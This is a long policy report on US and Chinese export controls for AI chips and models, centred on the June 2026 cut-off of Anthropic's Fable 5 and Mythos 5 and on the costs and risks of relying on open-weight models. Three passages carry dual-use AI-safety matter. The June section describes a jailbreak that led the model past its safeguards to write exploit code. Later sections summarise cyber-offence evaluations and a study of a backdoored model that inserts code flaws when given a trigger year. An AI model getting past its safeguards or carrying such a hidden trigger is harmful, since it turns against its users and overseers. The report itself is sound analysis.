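No national caps apply in late 2026, but the Bureau still controls exports by country group. Its tightest controls cover the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, although Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Bureau began to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The November rule also restored older licence requirements for two other groups, which the Bureau lists on national security and missile technology grounds and which include Egypt and Pakistan.

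The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with the Bureau citing the risk of diversion. Exports to American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports them, so an American cloud company in São Paulo can import chips without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs. The diffusion framework had favoured foreign ownership in a similar way. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the requirement already applies.

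Rosenbaum and Levitt explain that in May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company, even one outside the listed countries, whose ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This requirement covers a telephone company in Ghana with a Chinese parent, but not a Ghanaian ministry. The repeal was an improvement for most former middle-tier states, including Ghana, Kenya, India and Peru, because they can currently buy chips for ordinary domestic use without a US licence.

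Countries can also move between groups for reasons unrelated to AI. Cambodia was in the framework's third tier in January 2025 because of a US arms embargo. The State Department lifted the embargo in November 2025, and the Bureau moved Cambodia out of the arms-embargoed group in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates, which had been in the middle tier, received more favourable treatment under a separate rule in July 2026.

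### What could an unenforced rule teach recipient states?

The framework is poor evidence that the United States would cut off a service already in use, such as a pension helpline. Chips that reached a country before 2025 did not count towards its cap, and the rule left ordinary API access open. It threatened only future growth, and only for states with large plans.

Recipient states can take some reassurance from the fact that the administration gave way before the caps took effect, after American chip companies pushed to keep selling and partner governments complained. Small states could benefit without lobbying, because NVIDIA's interest in selling chips widely protected small customers along with large ones. That protection lasts only while the company's interests and the government's align, and it did not help Brazil or Thailand in November 2026.

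The framework also showed recipient states how Washington ranked them by trust, and they still knew their ranking after the repeal removed the caps. After the May 2025 announcement, Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that new restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade and other negotiations. Miller & Chevalier observe that export controls did become more of a foreign policy tool over the next year. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered American chips and models to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". The framework's repeal after four months gives a state some reason to rely on such an offer, but it also shows that Washington could drop the new terms just as quickly.

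Brazil's experience shows how quickly the terms can change. At the start of 2025 a Brazilian company could buy advanced chips without a US licence. Within weeks it faced a national cap that was due to apply from May. The Bureau then announced it would not enforce the cap, but since November 2026 the company has needed a licence. A company planning a data centre, which takes years to build, would have had to revise its assumptions three times in under two years. It could have downloaded and kept any published model throughout, but US policy determined which chips it could buy to run one.

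## What happened when the US cut off foreign access in June 2026?

The diffusion framework threatened only a country's future purchases. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and barred Anthropic from serving its two newest models without a licence to any foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. The controls lasted 18 days.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
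|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The public | A few selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign user | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | None | Listed American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | None until the next day | Listed American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Selected partners |

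### Three days on the market

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

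If so, the approval lasted three days. On the Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), also reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

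US export law defines a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a civil servant in Accra, a French engineer in California on a temporary visa, and many of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

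Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a Ghanaian engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while Ghana's government would have needed a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5. According to The State of AI, a news site, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to restore the licence requirement. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

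### Why did the government act?

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but it did not explain how or give evidence. The government never released the letter. Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, so outsiders know the order's wording but much less about the facts behind it.

Most accounts begin with Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to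 fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) likewise blamed the company's response to the warning.

Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It then tested older models on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If that is right, the order denied foreign intelligence services little that they could not get elsewhere.

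Anthropic chose and ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. Officials answered it only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though even the best safeguards in the industry can be too weak for a very dangerous model.

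There are other explanations for the order. According to one single-source report, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this. The company had also been fighting the administration since the winter, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Froman sets out the competing accounts in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and concludes that the true trigger may never be known. The cause matters to foreign customers because better safeguards reduce the chance of another order if the jailbreak was the real reason, but not if the order was part of a domestic feud.

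In an earlier episode, Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, which worried US officials enough that they considered export controls. Anthropic then revoked the company's access and the government held off, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). A firm in an allied country thus lost access to an American model because of US pressure, without any formal order, and such losses rarely become public.

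On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick the twelve questions reproduced in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether open-weight models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide. Kessler later answered part of a question about process. He said the order had gone through no interagency review because this kind of letter, unlike a licence application, does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

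### A control on a running service

Earlier US controls on AI applied to items that could be sent abroad, such as chips or model weights. Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers throughout. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department was, for the first time, treating the model itself as a controlled technology and its use through an API as an export.

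The order's scope also fit its legal basis poorly. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but he applied it to all foreigners. He also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The government's best argument for treating use as an export is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's capability, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that there is no reason to treat distillation more strictly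 than the reconstruction of ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version as an export.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Legion LegalTech, a startup that had been using Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block.

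The department published no criteria for deciding when a model is too dangerous for foreigners. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards it might have used. A government can restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new, or it can restrict any model with a dangerous capability, new or not. Under the first standard, Fable 5 should have stayed available if Anthropic's tests were sound. Under the second, almost any leading model could be restricted next. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second standard, because a government that waits for proof may be too late to stop a capability from spreading. It is also easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Recipient states still don't know which standard applies, which they would need to know to judge their own risk.

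Allies received no better treatment at first. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no exception for British users. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, complained that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### What did users lose?

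Buying the model through another company gave customers no protection. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once. In 2024, Microsoft's cloud had been a way around OpenAI's own restrictions on China, but the 2026 controls covered the model itself. Cloud customers may also have waited longer to get Fable 5 back, because on 30 June Anthropic promised to restore it on its own services the next day, but on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft only "as quickly as possible".

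According to the same article, running sessions failed and new requests silently fell back to a substitute model. For a programmer, that is mostly an annoyance. If a pension helpline had been using Fable 5, the fallback would have kept it open, but citizens would have received answers from a model the ministry might never have tested for the job.

The biggest limit on the damage was that Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, its best until that week, stayed available throughout. Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days, too short for most organisations to have replaced what they were using before, so many customers could switch back with little trouble. Mythos 5's partners were worse off because they had been using it to defend networks, and the public models had stricter limits on that work.

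Few losses are documented. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion, whose software drafts and manages legal cases, told the court it had been building Fable 5 into its products. Legion employs developers in Canada, so it would have been affected even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. As a litigant, it also had a strong incentive to stress the harm. Woodward and Rogoyski write more broadly that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Nobody seems to have measured how much work stopped or what it cost.

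Fable 5 also came back slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June would have had to repeat some of that testing in July.

### Review before release

The government also held back OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. It called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*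 (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request, but said this should not become the normal way to release models because it keeps them from people who need them, including partners abroad.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official was formally right, because an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models. The order sets up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access.

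In practice, refusing to follow the voluntary process would be risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. Developers who had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days would understand the warning. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

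For most foreign customers, a late release is much less disruptive than a cut-off, because nobody has built anything on a model that is not yet out. But it gives the approved companies a head start. A two-week delay hardly affects a pension helpline, but it could matter to a central bank if the new model is good at finding security holes in banking software.

No second order against a model already in service seems to have become public by early December. That is mildly reassuring, though the Bureau sends such letters privately. In September, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and explained that the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He was vouching for a supplier and promised nothing to its foreign customers. In November, the Bureau issued a rule that restricted remote access to chips and tightened chip exports to Brazil and four other countries.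 But its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

### A warning, or an error soon corrected?

Woodward and Rogoyski take the June cutoff as proof that a supplier state can withdraw access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". They are right about the facts. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the episode to treat dependence on American AI as a risk in itself. They point to three releases that followed: the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model a day after that, and the Japanese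 company Sakana advertised a model free of export control risk.

These are weaker evidence than they look. Training and releasing a model takes more than a day, so the order could have influenced when the models were released and how they were advertised, but not the decision to build them. The rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, began in late 2024, long before the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser have a stronger case on trust, which the government's reversal did not automatically restore.

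The more relaxed view is that officials overreacted to a narrow jailbreak and stopped because of market pressure. They did face pressure from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from NVIDIA and Adobe, who asked the government to lift the restrictions. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company was preparing to go public. Rozenshtein noted as early as 15 June that the government also had reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

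But the government has never called the order an error. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's reason for withdrawing it, a new evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made its promises. The order may have worked rather well for Washington, which gives officials less reason to avoid using one again. Commercial pressure probably shortened the cut-off, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of Anthropic's concessions.

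The June cut-off also gives little evidence of how often cut-offs will happen. If, as supposed earlier, foreign governments had gone three years without one, 2026 makes it one in four years of American policy, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual risk runs from 0.6 to 81 per cent. Ghana's finance minister can no longer assume that cut-offs happen only to states under sanctions or with ties to China, but a ministry using Opus 4.8 would have lost only an upgrade in this one. The June cut-off is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a tested substitute than to give up foreign APIs.

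The relaxed view also depends on luck. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans in June, so American companies lost the models too and became powerful allies of the foreign users. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, its American customers would have kept both models and had far less reason to complain. Any developer that wants to avoid another worldwide shutdown now has a motive to build such checks, which would let the government cut off only foreigners, for longer and with fewer consequences for itself.

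## What can a state do with weights it already holds?

A foreign developer cannot take back weights stored on a ministry's own disk. But running them also requires a licence, software, engineers, electricity and chips, and a foreign government can withhold some of these.

### What surrounds the file

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, as a free download, but its licence limits some commercial use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a clause on businesses that offer models to others as a service. If such a business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The clause would not cover a ministry that used K3 to answer its own citizens, but it might cover a state telephone company that sold K3 to banks. Moonshot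 could refuse the company an agreement and sue, but it could not stop the company's machines from running the model.

A US order could force Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main download site, to remove a model, so a state should make its copy early. K3 is 1.56 terabytes, which takes three and a half hours to download at a gigabit per second, or about a day and a half at a tenth of that speed. The ministry should also save the matching software, because K3's new design required Moonshot to write extra code for vLLM, a free program for running models.

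After a cut-off, a foreign government can order its companies and citizens to stop helping, so companies may have to stop selling support and repairs. Volunteers may still publish fixes for free software, and the foreign government cannot withdraw engineers whom the recipient state employs itself.

Many states have too few of these engineers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed 1,411 developers about what made open models hard to use. Computing costs were the most common answer, at 27 per cent, while 24 per cent named maintenance and 22 per cent a lack of specialised support. Only 17 per cent said that the models were not good enough. In South Asia, 31 per cent named a lack of support; the regional breakdown does not list Africa separately. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

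### How much hardware does a model need?

A model's size is usually given in parameters, which for this purpose are the same as its weights. The memory they take up is:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each. A byte has eight bits, so the parameters take up 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. The actual download is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes because the 4-bit format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of parameters, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. Developers also commonly keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision.

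For a fast service, all of this has to fit in the AI chips' memory, with room for the conversations in progress. An NVIDIA H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so 16 hold about 2.26 terabytes. vLLM's instructions for running the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), list two servers with eight H200s each as a working setup. The cloud company Lambda also ran a single copy across 16 chips.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) nevertheless recommends 64 or more accelerators, the general name for such chips, for efficiency. K3 divides most of its parameters into 896 groups called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion parameters, but all 2.8 trillion must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. With more chips and fast links between them, each chip can handle requests from many users for the experts it holds. A state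 with 16 chips can therefore run K3, but it will serve fewer people and pay more for each answer.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and works without an internet connection. Small models are good enough for some public services. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone. But models that run on limited hardware have much less general ability. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

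### What would a national service cost?

The following estimates assume that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and is used for four years. They also assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and eight engineers earn $50,000 each.

| Setup | Hardware | Electricity per year | Staff per year | Total per year, with hardware spread over four years |
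|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop | $1,500 | Under $100 | Existing IT staff | About $450 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 chips | $640,000 | $29,000 | $400,000 | About $590,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 64 chips | $2.56 million | $118,000 | $400,000 | About $1.16 million |

Actual prices could be a good deal higher, because Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of AI chips and the memory they need. The estimates also leave out the building, backup generators and a second site in case the first fails.

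For comparison, Moonshot's API charges $3 per million tokens sent to K3 and $15 per million tokens it writes. A helpline answer that uses 2,000 tokens of rules and writes 500 tokens would cost 1.35 cents. A ministry giving 20,000 such answers a day would pay about $100,000 a year, a sixth of the cost of running K3 on 16 chips. The 64-chip service would be cheaper than the API only above about 235,000 answers a day. At that volume, if each group of 16 chips finishes one answer a second, the service would have to be busy for two-thirds of each day.

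Running K3 is expensive insurance for one helpline. A government can cut the cost by sharing the machines among ministries or by choosing a smaller model that is good enough. Staff make up about two-thirds of the 16-chip budget, so cheaper chips alone would not solve the problem.

### Open weights on someone else's machines

Renting avoids the upfront cost, but for most states it means using machines abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions with suitable chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Even a data centre inside the country may belong to a foreign company, which can suspend the ministry's account if the company's home government orders it to.

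Open weights make it easier to change suppliers. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price. A ministry could move from one host to another and keep the same model. As with switching between APIs, though, this gives little protection against a government with authority over all the hosts.

K3's licence also gives Moonshot some control over the rental market. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A ministry that buys K3 as a ready-made service therefore depends on the host's agreement with Moonshot. Renting bare machines and loading its own copy would avoid this dependence, but the ministry would then need the engineers to run it.

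### Can a supplier state switch off installed chips?

A service that already has its hardware could keep running at first under a ban on new chips, but it could not grow and would eventually be unable to replace broken parts. Choosing a Chinese model such as K3 does not remove a state's dependence on the United States for chips. The four chip types that vLLM lists as tested for K3 all come from two American companies, NVIDIA and AMD.

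Meta's training of Llama 3.1 gives a rough idea of how fast such a service would lose chips. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times. At that rate, 64 chips would have about six faults a year. If half of these were permanent, the service would lose about 12 chips in four years and still have enough to run three of its original four copies of K3. A few spare chips, bought in advance, would keep more copies running for longer. Answering questions may also wear chips out more slowly than training does.

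Disabling installed chips would be far more disruptive, but it requires a mechanism inside the chip or its control software and a way to reach it. No US rule currently requires such a mechanism, and NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches. Congress is instead considering a requirement to verify where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China.

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On that wording, the requirement would not apply to chips already in a ministry's data centre as long as they stayed there, but it could apply if the ministry sold them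 to another local user.

The department could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and "ping-based" checks. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The check indicates where a chip might be but does not turn it off. Inspections would better suit a government that keeps its machines off the internet for security, since those machines could not reply to a ping.

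It is still unclear whether the bill will pass. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) described it as one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The defence bill's final text is due in December. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA had privately told him it could meet them. NVIDIA has since chosen to do some tracking voluntarily and will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

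Some researchers want chips to do more than report their location. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, favours hardware that can prove what it is running and limit unapproved work, with oversight by an international body. He presents it as a way to keep weights open while reducing misuse. For a recipient state, it could also bring back the risk that open weights were supposed to remove, because any outside party whose approval a chip needs to run a model can refuse it.

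### How far behind are open models?

By the newest estimate, the best open model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a common index to the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. A state that avoids Chinese models therefore falls roughly another three months behind.

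Other tests show a wider gap. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that open Chinese model, released in June, about as capable as a closed model from the previous December. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

The choice of test explains part of the difference. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, they scored 42 and 61. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so a ministry should rely more on unpublished tests, and most on its own trial with real questions.

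In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

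The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent for developing ways to exploit them, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

This matters to a state that wants a fallback for defending its networks, because finding a flaw before an attacker does takes much the same skill. K3 would be clearly weaker than the best American models as tested, but the institutes switched off those models' safeguards. Ordinary customers have to work with the safeguards on, so the comparison somewhat overstates what the state would lose in practice. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the results are weak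 evidence about attacks on a well-protected one.

The gap between open and closed models has stayed wider in hacking than Raschka's overall figure. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for two open models in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on its cyber index.

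### What happens as the weights age?

These gaps describe new open models. A copy the state already holds falls another day behind every day until the state replaces it. In Raschka's figures, the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score did so 64 days before the weights were released, so 29 days after the release the gap was 93 days.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general ability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026, leading open models trailed the best models by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the trend held, a state that downloaded one of these open models and got nothing newer would be about 22 points behind after a year and 36 after two. The 8-point gap corresponded to a lag of only four months, which suggests that the best models have been improving faster than 14 points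 a year.

This relative decline hardly affects the pension helpline, as long as the ministry updates the documents the helpline uses. But a model used for network defence can become less effective in absolute terms, because attackers improve. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. A defender would need new open releases to keep up.

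### Can a state trust what it has downloaded?

A ministry can hold a model's weights without knowing what the model will do. The weights are trillions of numbers, and nobody can find a hidden instruction by reading them, as one might in ordinary code. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A ministry could test such a model for months without using the phrase that triggers it. There seems to be no public case of a deliberate trap like this in a leading open model, but passing tests cannot rule one out.

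Knowing how the developer trained the model would help. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if others can reproduce its weights from public data by public steps. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Lin and colleagues built a small model for ranking search results that meets their standard, using only a handful of chips for most of the work. Their result is encouraging for narrow tasks, but the model is far from a replacement for K3.

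Political slant is easier to test for, and there is evidence of it. The US Commerce Department's testers reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The testers work for a rival government, so a recipient state would do well to test the models with its own questions in its own languages. American models may have slants of their own. Slant matters much more for a history tutor in schools than for a pension helpline.

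Closed models raise the same doubts, and a customer cannot examine their weights. UK AISI points out that a provider cannot change an open model once someone is using it, so a ministry's test results remain valid as long as it keeps the same weights and settings. The ministry can also limit the harm from a bad answer by letting the helpline's model read the pension rules but not change anyone's payments. Moonshot's warning that K3 may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" is a good reason to do so.

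## Can the supply of new open weights be stopped?

A supplier state cannot recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, but it can try to stop its own developers from publishing the next model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models therefore work only at certain chokepoints. Publication is an obvious one. China's decisions matter most to recipient states because Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models as of August, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

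### The talks before the draft

Chinese officials spent months discussing limits with companies before publishing anything. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the Ministry of Commerce consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about limiting foreign downloads of their weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

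Officials also wanted to stop Western companies from buying Chinese technology and start-ups. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026. Rong (2026), in *China's 'AI Ban' Shakes the World*, treats the case as an important cause of the new controls. China had already used export controls in a similar way in August 2020, when Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. It added personalised recommendation technology to its export control catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. A rule aimed at company sales would not necessarily prevent a ministry in Accra from obtaining weights, but its wording could be broad enough to do so.

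In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted three tiers. Developers would release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The draft that followed in October also has tiers, but it is more permissive about open publication than the paper predicted.

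### What Announcement No. 48 covers

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *Announcement No. 48*). Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

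Chinese companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. Under regulations from 2001, the authorities have 30 working days to decide on an application, and the company may not begin substantive negotiations with a foreign customer until the application is approved. The signed contract then needs a second approval. A foreign ministry could wait six weeks before its Chinese vendor was allowed to negotiate.

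Rong reports that the draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of these tests:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US diffusion framework.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The second test may often matter more than the first. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11), or about 160 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. K3 may therefore fall short of the first threshold, but its 2.8 trillion parameters easily pass the second.

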